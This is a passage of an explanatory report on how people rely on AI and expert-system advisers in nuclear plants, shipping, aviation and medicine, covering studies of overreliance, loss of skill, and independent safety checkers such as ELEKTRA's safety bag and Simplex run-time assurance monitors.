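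The operators did better with the control panel alone than with the second screen added. Blackman and Gilmore urge caution about this result, because their panel already brought all the necessary readings and controls together on one screen, which control rooms of the time did not. They could not tell whether the second screen divided the operators' attention, was too unfamiliar, or did not suit the task. The second screen gave no advice, so the experiment did not test an expert system, but it shows that extra information can make performance worse even when it is correct.

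### Tracking procedures and finding faults

In an emergency, reactor operators follow written procedures step by step, and a single accident can require several procedures at once. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for US power companies, developed an expert system to track these procedures. It read the state of the plant, suggested which procedures seemed to apply, and recorded which steps the operators had taken. According to *Verification of EPRI's nuclear power plant Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS)*, the version for boiling water reactors had 601 rules and received 380 readings from the plant, updated every eight seconds.

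*Testing an expert system* (Spurgin, Orvis and colleagues, 1988) describes a test that exposed control-room crews to accidents on plant simulators, with and without the tracker, and measured their responses. The abstracts for this test and for the automated response tree leave out whether the operators did better, so neither test can count as evidence that such aids help.

The clearest success in diagnosis came from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. In spring 1991, researchers there tested DISKET, a rule-based expert system from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute that identifies what has gone wrong in a plant. Operators worked on a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor, with or without DISKET. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System Developed for the Nuclear Industry* reports that operators who used it made better diagnoses.

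Operators with DISKET also took a direct and narrow route to the cause, while those without it searched much more broadly. A narrow search saves time if the program's rules cover the fault. If they don't, as the three coolant rules did not cover the leak at Three Mile Island, a crew that has stopped looking elsewhere may take longer to find it. A fair test of a program like DISKET therefore has to include faults that its rules don't cover.

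### Paper procedures against a screen

The Halden researchers also turned emergency procedures into a computer program called COPMA. Operators using paper manuals complained that they had trouble finding the right procedure and lost their place when they moved between pages. If they took pages out, they could mix them up or lose them. In the United States, about 69 percent of reports on incidents at nuclear plants listed problems with procedures as a contributing factor.

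The second version, COPMA-II, showed a list of all the procedures, the steps of the current procedure, and a flowchart of the whole sequence. Completed steps appeared in yellow, the current step in red and later steps in blue. The program could monitor chosen readings and notify the operators when one reached a given value. It was closer to an interactive manual than to an expert system because it did not diagnose faults, although its automatic checks had the same if-then form as an expert system's rules.

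In *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*, Converse (1995) tested the manual on eight teams of two licensed operators, who had seven to 18 years of experience. The test plant, at North Carolina State University, was a one-ninth-scale working model of a real reactor plant, with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel and Freon instead of water. The operators had two hours of instruction and two hours of practice, divided equally between running the plant with paper procedures and with COPMA-II.

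Each team first raised and lowered the reactor's power using both paper procedures and COPMA-II. It then dealt with two accidents, a small coolant leak and a burst steam generator tube, using paper for one and COPMA-II for the other.

| Measure | Changing power | Coolant leak | Burst tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | No significant difference | Fewer with COPMA-II | No significant difference |
| Time to start responding | No significant difference | Shorter with paper | Shorter with paper |
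| Time to finish | No significant difference | Shorter with paper | Shorter with COPMA-II |

Across the two accidents, the teams made about half as many errors with COPMA-II as on paper, but they took longer to start, averaging 297 seconds compared with 209. Converse argues that errors usually matter more in an accident than a slow start. In the coolant leak, however, the start time was measured to the operator's first attempt to shut down the reactor. A delay there matters a great deal if the plant relies on the operator to shut it down, but little if it shuts down automatically.

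The result for errors is weaker than it looks because Converse counted any deviation from the best sequence of steps as an error, including looking ahead. Several operators said that COPMA-II did not let them skip ahead, as they could easily do with paper. Part of the difference may therefore come from the program preventing a habit that is harmless and could even be useful in a real accident.

Each accident also involved only four teams using COPMA-II and four others using paper, so one or two unusually good teams can shift the result for that accident. Three of the eight teams made significantly fewer errors with COPMA-II, and the other five showed no significant difference. The operators did not consistently rate either kind of procedure as more demanding.

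The original COPMA had done worse in an earlier test, where operators worked more slowly with it than with paper. The researchers blamed the teams' behaviour, noting that some were unusually cautious or kept checking readings that the program was already monitoring. An automatic check saves operators no time unless they trust it enough to stop checking for themselves.

### Two years on a tanker

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute began work on an expert system for piloting, the skill of steering a ship through confined waters. It ran as part of the navigation system on the tanker *Exxon Benicia* and used radar, position data and electronic charts. It also contained local knowledge of the route to the oil terminal in Valdez.

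*Smart Charts, Smart Bridge* (Grabowski and Sanborn, 1995) illustrates how the expert system worked, using the example of a tanker entering Prince William Sound. Another tanker is leaving in the opposite lane. The system tracks it but raises no alarm, because both ships are in their proper lanes. A cruise ship then approaches on a crossing course. Once the cruise ship is less than 8 nautical miles away and the system detects a risk of collision, an alarm sounds and the chart shows a recommended turn to the right. The officer can accept the new course, change it or reject it. The system repeats its reasoning every 15 to 24 seconds, which proved fast enough for a ship.

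The same two researchers later compared voyages with and without the system. *Human performance and embedded intelligent technology in safety-critical systems* (Grabowski and Sanborn, 2003) covers 16 voyages over two years and 91 captains, ship's officers, and local pilots, who come aboard to guide the ship. Each voyage included a trip into Valdez and a trip out, and the researchers divided each trip into eight stretches. They obtained data for 247 stretches, 136 with the expert system and 111 with the ordinary navigation system alone. The crew knew which kind of voyage they were on.

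Grabowski and Sanborn also rated the difficulty of each stretch. Clear weather and no traffic meant low stress, a single problem such as ice or heavy traffic meant medium stress, and a combination of problems meant high stress. The table shows the differences they count as significant.

| Stress | Stretches | Distance from planned route | Distance when passing other ships | Use of the touch screen |
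|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 110 | No significant difference | Smaller with the expert system | No significant difference |
| Medium | 98 | Smaller without it | Smaller with the expert system | More with the expert system |
| High | 39 | Smaller without it | No significant difference | More with the expert system |

The ship also kept to its route more consistently with the expert system when stress was low, but more consistently without it when stress was high. Grabowski and Sanborn conclude that officers used the system most in difficult conditions, when it no longer improved their performance. One captain told them that the system was useful if he could take his time reading the display, but less so if he was in a hurry.

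This conclusion is uncertain, partly because Grabowski and Sanborn treat a smaller passing distance as better. Earlier studies had linked it to staying close to the planned route, but the expert system warned about ships that would pass within two miles, so by its standard a smaller distance could mean more danger. Without this measure, the study shows little benefit at low stress beyond a steadier course.

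Screen touches are also a poor measure of how much officers relied on the advice. An officer had to touch the screen to accept a new course and silence the alarm, so officers would touch the screen in response to alarms even if they did not value the system. Grabowski and Sanborn did not record what the officers used the system for.

Some of the differences may be due to chance. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 20. Grabowski and Sanborn accept odds of up to about one in 11, and they made dozens of comparisons. The same people also sailed many of the stretches, so the observations are not independent. The authors warn that they have too few difficult stretches to support statistical conclusions about high stress.

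The observations of crew behavior are easier to interpret. Some crews used the system constantly and others less often, and crews used it more when the captain was visibly enthusiastic. Captains and pilots discussed its recommendations, while junior officers mostly looked up the current route and the weather. Hardly anyone used it for docking, because its developers had put little docking knowledge into it and officers preferred to look out of the window. Officers and pilots tended to have more confidence in the ordinary navigation system, though these differences were not significant.

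### What nuclear plants had in service

Most nuclear plants had not yet put an expert system in front of operators, as researchers had done in the simulators and on the tanker. The IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990) lists about 40 applications known to a meeting of specialists in October 1988, and notes that it probably omits others, particularly from the United States and Japan. Most countries committed to the technology were still building prototypes. The systems already in use were mainly sets of rules on personal computers, and the more sophisticated ones were still under development.

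Many of the 40 systems did jobs away from the control desk, such as diagnosing turbine vibrations, choosing which fuel channel to refill next, or training staff to deal with a burst steam generator tube. The planned effort ranged from two person-months to 24 person-years. A British feasibility study for a plant monitor concluded that conventional software suited the monitor's data better. The specialists also criticised many developers for building their systems casually.

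All the types of expert system that the specialists considered advised a person, except for a small group that controlled process equipment directly. The specialists ruled out giving an expert system authority over people, and they expected existing plant safety methods to stay the same.

The position had changed little by 1996. In its 1998 report on a meeting held in Manchester that year, the IAEA judged expert systems and neural networks not mature enough for emergencies, and advised against letting expert systems control safety-related equipment without a person in between. One reason was that a program with many rules takes longer to reach a conclusion, and no commercial tool could guarantee an answer within a fixed time. A late answer is tolerable from an advisory program that can only read plant data, but a controller that responds too late may do harm. It was also hard to check the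 rules and to convince regulators, which counted against giving the programs more authority.

The unpredictability of severe accidents was another reason to have expert systems advise operators rather than act on their own. Designers usually give computers the tasks that involve large amounts of data or high precision, and leave those that need judgement to people. An extreme accident floods operators with data, which a computer can help them handle, but it also needs judgement because nobody can specify the right response in advance.

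Siemens built an advisory system for a slower process, the water chemistry of a nuclear plant. Siemens engineers Fandrich and Metzner describe it in the IAEA report. It used readings from sensors and the plant's laboratory, at intervals from one second to half an hour. One rule inferred a leak in the turbine condenser when conductivity rose in several parts of the water circuit but stayed constant in the water added from outside.

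The Siemens program used fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true. The three coolant rules need a fixed threshold above which radiation counts as "high", but in this program a conductivity reading could be "high" to a degree of 0.3 or 0.8, and the diagnosis came with a confidence score. Fandrich and Metzner say that many expert system projects failed, often because the developers had not represented uncertainty adequately. They were describing their own company's alternative, so they had an interest in this explanation.

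### When engineers had to become programmers

Some plants let their own staff, who knew the equipment, add cause-and-effect rules to the expert system. The system was supposed to make their knowledge available without an additional specialist. Instead, according to the IAEA, plant engineers became knowledge engineers, the specialists who translate expertise into rules. The IAEA attributes this to a complicated rule language, elaborate checks on every new rule, and a badly designed interface.

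A better language and interface would have removed two of these causes. The checks are harder to give up, because a wrong rule can lead to wrong advice in a dangerous plant. Simplifying the checks saves engineers time but gives them less reason to trust the result.

Expert systems ran into similar trouble as they grew. Many began as quick prototypes, with one knowledge engineer writing down what one expert said and no separate design stage. Users liked this because they could see the program early and ask for changes. With a larger program, however, several people had to work together without written requirements, and the number of rules could grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In older plants, nobody had recorded all the small changes to the equipment over the years, so an expert system based on the official drawings could also describe the plant incorrectly.

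### Why the results differ

Differences in measurement probably explain part of the variation. The operators' comments on COPMA-II show how the definition of an error could favour the program. On the tanker, the passing distances could make the expert system look either helpful or harmful.

An aid's effect also seems to depend on what the operators had before. A second screen made things worse for Blackman and Gilmore's operators, whose control panel already showed what they needed. COPMA-II replaced a manual that had known faults, and it appears to have reduced errors. These results fit the idea that an aid helps when it provides something the operators lacked, but the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

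Time pressure is a plausible explanation for the tanker case and for the slow starts with COPMA-II, because an operator in an emergency may not have time to read advice. Lack of practice could also explain the slow starts, since the COPMA-II teams had practiced with the program for only an hour after years of using paper. Converse did not find that teams did better in their second accident than in their first, but two accidents are too few to rule out a learning effect.

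Another possibility is that expert systems help most with difficult tasks. DISKET and COPMA-II support this, because DISKET improved diagnosis and COPMA-II made a difference only in accidents. The response tree counts against it, because finding a route for cooling water among failed equipment is also difficult. None of these experiments varied the task, the amount of practice or the time available on its own, so they cannot show which matters most.

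### Testing a trained model with a crew

A language model could remove some of the practical obstacles. It can read procedures in ordinary English, so a plant's engineers would not need to learn a rule language. They would still have to check its answers, and a model that reads outdated drawings would repeat the mistakes in them.

We cannot tell from the trials of expert systems how well a crew would perform with such a model. The form of the advice may matter, as it did for the radiologists who worked with GPT-4. But the radiologists read one case at a time and did not have to deal with alarms or a reactor heating up while they worked.

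To find out whether an AI adviser makes a plant safer, researchers would have to count how often crews fail to take the correct action. Suppose the adviser reduces HSE's figure of one failure in ten demands to one in 20. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of significance, the number of simulated emergencies needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

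where *p*₁ is the failure rate without the adviser and *p*₂ the rate with it. The factor 7.84 comes from the chosen chance of detection and level of significance. With *p*₁ = 0.10 and *p*₂ = 0.05, the formula gives 431, so the researchers need about 860 emergencies in total. Converse had 16.

At four emergencies a day, such a trial would take about seven months of simulator time, and the supplier might replace the model before it ended. Smaller trials can still measure how quickly crews find a fault and how often they follow wrong advice, if the researchers include cases in which the model is wrong.

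## Relying on advice too much or too little

Hospitals and power companies often defend an AI adviser by saying that a person makes the final decision. That person is a safeguard only if they reject the advice when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice. It includes failing to act because the AI gave no warning, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls an error of omission. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, and it can do as much damage.

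### How a supervisor can make the result worse

Suppose an AI gives advice in 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them. The operator accepts 90 percent of the right advice and 70 percent of the wrong advice. When the operator rejects advice, they have to find the answer alone. They succeed in 80 percent of these cases if the advice was right, but in only 50 percent if it was wrong, because cases the AI gets wrong tend to be harder.

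| Operator's response | Advice right (900 cases) | Advice wrong (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 810 correct | 70 wrong |
| Rejects it and finds the right answer | 72 correct | 15 correct |
| Rejects it and gets the answer wrong | 18 wrong | 15 wrong |

Together, the operator and the machine are right in 810 + 72 + 15 = 897 cases, or 89.7 percent. This is slightly less than the machine alone, because the operator corrects 15 of its errors but changes 18 of its right answers to wrong ones. If the operator accepted only 30 percent of the wrong advice, they would correct 35 errors and the pair would be right 91.7 percent of the time.

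This operator is a much weaker safeguard than the one HSE assumes. Of the 100 pieces of wrong advice, 85 still lead to a wrong answer, whereas HSE assumes the operator fails one time in ten. If the oncologist and the pharmacist in the dosing AI's fault tree each let 85 percent of overdoses through, the expected rate would rise from 1 overdose in 100,000 recommendations to about 72 in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 0.85 × 0.85).

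An operator's mistakes do more harm when the machine is more accurate. With the same habits, an operator would raise accuracy from 70 percent to 73.1 percent with one machine, but lower it from 99 percent to 97.2 percent with a better one. In practice people would probably come to accept more of the better machine's advice, including the rare piece that is wrong.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

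In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising a good machine is hard. She wrote mainly about industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people with the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

One of those tasks is watching the computer. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

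The operator is also supposed to judge the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes those decisions better than a person, and it may weigh more readings, and faster, than a person can follow. The operator can then judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. An oncologist in this position would probably notice a dose ten times too high but might well miss one 20 percent too high.

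Taking over is harder still because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual, and without a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire that feel.

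Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. The operators of her day had learned their skills on manual controls, and she doubted that later generations would have those skills. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to procedures and training. Designers use both to make people behave more uniformly, but both work only because people adapt them to the situation.

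Bainbridge also gives examples of underreliance. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. In an experiment she cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

### Technicians, pilots and blood banks

Many early expert systems treated the user mainly as a source of data. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used such a system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system chose the tests, and the technicians carried them out and typed in the results. This broke down when an instruction was unclear, a technician made a mistake, or the rules did not cover the equipment's condition. Technicians who used their own idea of the fault to steer the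 system did better than those who just followed along.

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment on how the form of advice affects people's decisions. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute flights heading into bad weather. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program. In one of the four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program treated the weather forecast as certain. If asked to avoid all turbulence and rain, it recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together.

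| Version of the program | Pilots who chose the poor route |
|---|---|
| Pilots sketched routes, and the program calculated fuel and arrival times | 1 of 10 |
| Pilots could also ask the program for a route | 3 of 10 |
| The program also suggested a route without being asked | 4 of 10 |

Another report by the same team, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, stresses that one design made four times as many pilots accept a poor route. But with only ten pilots in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30 percent of the time.

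The pilots also thought aloud while they worked, and we learn more about their choices from their comments than from the counts. Nine of the ten who received an automatic suggestion worked out at least one quite different route, so few accepted the suggestion blindly. Several rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence near its end, then accepted the program's route without considering that the forecast might be wrong. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore think the label "overreliance" is too shallow to guide a designer.

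Some pilots also chose worse routes when they planned without suggestions. In another case, four of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose a route that took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel, partly because some of them never looked at the winds. On the flight to San Antonio, one pilot went east around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the better route required.

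A program can also comment on the user's work instead of recommending an answer. Researchers at Ohio State University tried this in the 1990s with blood-bank technologists, who identify antibodies in patients' blood. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* describes a pilot study with 32 technologists. In one version, the program completed parts of the analysis on request. In the other, the technologists did the whole analysis while the program criticised their work. The first version led to 29 percent more errors.

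Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared a program that criticised the user's work with no program at all. Technologists who had the program made fewer misdiagnoses across four cases, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in 200,000 times. The study did not test a program that simply gave the answer, so it does not show how much better criticism is than an ordinary recommendation.

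### Why doctors override drug alerts

Hospital prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies, high doses and drugs that interact. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of these alerts.

Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous. The software detects 18 of them but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, which adds 499 false alarms. Only 18 of the 517 alerts, or about one in 29, are for dangerous prescriptions. A doctor who overrides every alert saves a lot of time and is right about 28 times out of 29, but also overrides the alerts for all 18 dangerous prescriptions.

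A high override rate is weak evidence that doctors rely too little on alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) classified about half of the overrides it reviewed as appropriate. A hospital has to examine a sample of overridden alerts to find out which kinds doctors wrongly ignore. It can then remove the alerts that are almost never useful, although each removal may let a rare dangerous prescription through.

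Workload also affects how much people rely on advice. Bainbridge quotes an earlier study in which people let the computer make most of the assignments when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. An advisory system that crews rely on when work is quiet may therefore have little influence in an emergency.

### Clinicians misled by AI

Experience reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

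| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. Outside the laboratory, they might become suspicious of a product that made so many mistakes, or trust a better one even more.

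Doctors have made similar mistakes with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. One group's advice had no errors, while the other's had deliberate errors in three cases. The group given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group. The training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

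*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without it. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. This could be a particular problem with language models, whose answers may combine many claims from different sources.

Junior staff seem to be most at risk of relying too much on advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, more training reduced the odds of automation bias by about 91 percent, although the sample was small. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most German trainees in general practice said that doctors remained responsible for the decisions, but three recalled a case in which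 a language model's output could have strongly influenced them.

Results from real clinics are scarcer and less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, so the doctors had probably not copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

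*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that researchers pay too much attention to whether clinicians accept an AI's output and overlook other ways it can be useful. For example, a tool might save an oncologist ten minutes of reading without changing any decisions. This is a fair criticism of how hospitals judge an AI's overall value, but a hospital that relies on oncologists to catch wrong doses still has to know how often they do.

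### Loss of skill

A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland suggested that Bainbridge's warning about fading skills also applies to doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń and colleagues, followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at procedures done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

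The study was not randomised, and its critics offered other explanations for the decline. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved before it arrived. Either the AI was of little use or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. Three months is a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. The result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it does not establish that the AI caused the decline.

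In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' skills at handling the controls and scanning the instruments were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. Supervising an AI adviser relies mainly on this kind of thinking.

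Doctors who train with AI from the start may never develop clinical reasoning skills. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes this worry, but the warnings it cites come from opinion papers and surveys, which cannot measure whether trainees reason less well.

### Chatbots for reactor staff

Research on how much nuclear plant staff rely on AI has barely started. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers on what makes people trust automation and AI. They are interested in a chatbot for VIPER, a program that helps engineers assess equipment and plan maintenance. Operators could ask the chatbot about the plant's state instead of collecting the readings themselves.

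Such a chatbot would remove one of the operator's own checks. Operators who collect the readings themselves may notice one that makes no sense, but if they read only a summary, they see whatever the model included. Yamani and colleagues point out that staff may draw wrong conclusions if they miss an error, and may stop trusting the chatbot if they notice one.

The reviewed research is a poor guide to what reactor staff would do. In some studies people relied more on automation when the stakes were high, and in others less. People's trust in an AI also depended on its reputation and on how human it seemed, neither of which makes its answers more accurate. According to the review, nobody has yet studied how the particular risks of running a nuclear plant affect trust in language models. The team has begun experiments on whether colour-coding a model's confidence changes how people use its answers,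 and is comparing students with employees of Idaho National Laboratory.

### Which remedies work

Of the remedies that researchers have tested, having the system criticize a person's decision instead of recommending one has the most encouraging results. In the blood-bank pilot study, technologists made about 22 percent fewer errors when the system criticized their work than when it completed parts of it for them. A system that criticizes can also work with an incomplete knowledge base. According to DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, this makes it suitable for open-ended fields in which nobody could write down all the relevant knowledge. A dosing AI of this kind would wait for the oncologist to enter a dose and respond only if it found a problem.

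The oncologist would still have to work out every dose, so the hospital would save little time. The oncologist might also take silence as approval when the AI had failed to recognise the problem. In a fast accident, a crew may not have time to draw up a plan for the program to criticise.

**Answering first** means the operator commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested this with veterinary radiologists. Those who had recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. This can reduce overall accuracy. Suppose the operator in the worked example accepts 50 percent of the wrong advice instead of 70 percent, but only 80 percent of the right advice instead of 90. The operator corrects 25 of the AI's errors and introduces 36, and the pair is right 88.9 percent of the time instead of 89.7. Answering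 first is then worthwhile only if the errors it prevents are more dangerous than the ones it adds.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the program show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They also warn that people may fixate on the options shown and overlook a better one. This may have happened to the radiologists who saw GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses.

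**Stated confidence** is easy to add to an AI's advice. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang and colleagues found that showing a model's confidence helped people trust it more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not, but their decisions did not become more accurate. To improve on a low-confidence answer, a person still needs knowledge that the AI lacks. Stated confidence can also do harm when a wrong answer comes with high confidence.

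**Practice without the aid** is meant to preserve the knowledge that the other three remedies depend on. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is too dangerous, giving them regular practice on a simulator. The evidence is indirect, because it shows that unused skills fade but not how much practice operators need to catch an AI's errors.

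A simulator is the right place for operators to practise rejecting wrong advice. Bainbridge warns against making a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. But simulator time is expensive and takes crews away from the plant.

A hospital could instead switch off its dosing AI for a random tenth of patients whose treatment is routine. Those patients would lose whatever benefit the AI brings, so the hospital would need a second specialist to check their doses. The oncologists would stay in practice, and the hospital could regularly measure how well they work without the AI.

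## Independent checks on what the AI may do

People who supervise an AI fail to stop many of its errors, and may have no time to step in when it controls a process directly. Engineers therefore add an independent checker, a separate and usually simpler component that can block or override the AI's commands. The checker only has to recognise dangerous commands, which is often much easier than finding the best one.

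### ELEKTRA's two channels

In a railway station, an interlocking system keeps a signal at red unless the track ahead is clear and the points (the movable rails that steer a train) are in the right position. Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic interlocking called ELEKTRA in 1985 and put the first one into operation in 1989. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports that about 15 were running by 1995.

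ELEKTRA has two channels, which are separate programs written in different ways. When a dispatcher requests a route for a train, the first channel works out which points to move and which signals to change. The second, known as a safety bag, holds rules about what must never happen and compares each command with the state of the station. A signal changes only if both channels agree.

Suppose the last wagon of a freight train is still on the points, and a programming mistake makes the first channel miss it. The first channel then commands a green signal for the next train. A rule in the safety bag forbids green while any part of the route is occupied, so the signal stays red.

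The safety bag is a small expert system. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype for ELEKTRA with about 100 to 200 safety rules. The IAEA later advised against using expert systems as unsupervised controllers, but ELEKTRA's rules can only refuse a command, and a wrong refusal delays trains. If a rule is missing, the railway relies on the first channel, which usually gets the command right.

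ELEKTRA also runs on triplicated computers. If one of the three breaks, the other two can outvote it and carry on. All three run the same program, so triplication does not protect against a mistake in it, and ELEKTRA needs the second channel as well. Thales, a later supplier, lists the system as approved for SIL 4, the strictest level.

### Switching to a backup in time

Refusing a command works on a railway because a red signal leaves the trains in a safe state. A chemical reactor may go on heating up whether or not anybody sends it a command, so its checker also needs a way to bring the temperature down. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems. It combines a complex controller, which may be a trained model, with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor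 repeats the same steps many times a minute:

1. Read the state of the process and the command that the complex controller proposes.
2. Calculate the worst state the process could reach under that command before the next check.
3. If the backup could still recover from that state, pass the command on.
4. Otherwise, give control to the backup.
5. Return control to the complex controller once the process meets a release condition.

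Suppose an AI controls the heater of a reactor that must never exceed 150 °C. At full power, the heater raises the temperature by 2 °C per second. The backup turns off the heater and opens a cooling valve, but switching over and stopping the rise takes 15 seconds. In that time the temperature can rise by 2 × 15 = 30 °C, so the monitor has to switch to the backup at 150 − 30 = 120 °C. If it switched only at 149 °C, the reactor could reach 179 °C.

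A real monitor needs further allowances. If it checks the temperature only every five seconds, the temperature can rise for 20 seconds instead of 15, and the thermometer may read 3 °C too low. The monitor then has to switch at 150 − 2 × 20 − 3 = 107 °C. If the product forms best at 115 °C, the backup would keep interrupting normal production. Installing faster cooling that needs only 8 seconds would raise the switching point to 121 °C. How freely the AI can operate therefore depends largely on how good the backup is.

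*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the same idea with a car driving towards a wall. It distinguishes the states in which the car has not hit the wall from the smaller set of states in which it can still stop in time. A car with speed *v* and maximum braking *a* needs a distance of *v*² / 2*a* to stop. At 100 miles per hour and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres. A car travelling at this speed two feet from the wall has not hit it yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the process inside the smaller set.

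The release condition prevents control from passing back and forth between the AI and the backup. If the AI regained control as soon as the reactor fell below 120 °C, it might heat the reactor straight back up and trigger the monitor again. A latched monitor leaves the backup in control until, say, the temperature is below 100 °C and an operator has approved returning control to the AI.

Simplex is attractive for AI mainly because the monitor works the same way whatever is inside the complex controller. Developers can retrain the AI without verifying the monitor again, although they have to restart any count of failure-free tests on the AI itself. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the complex controller. Every time the AI drives the reactor towards its limit, safety depends on a monitor, a thermometer and a valve, each of which sometimes fails.

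The guarantee also depends on the numbers used to derive it. Some chemical reactions release heat faster as they get hotter, and in such a reactor the temperature could rise by much more than 30 °C in 15 seconds. The reactor would then overheat despite a correct proof that the monitor always switches at 120 °C.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Engineers call this kind of supervision run-time assurance, because it happens while the system is running. One of its best-known successes involved a human controller, a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student over the radio to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system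 then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The air force had begun installing the system less than two years earlier.

The collision system did not need information about why the aircraft was diving, so it would have responded the same way whether the pilot was unconscious or a neural network was faulty.

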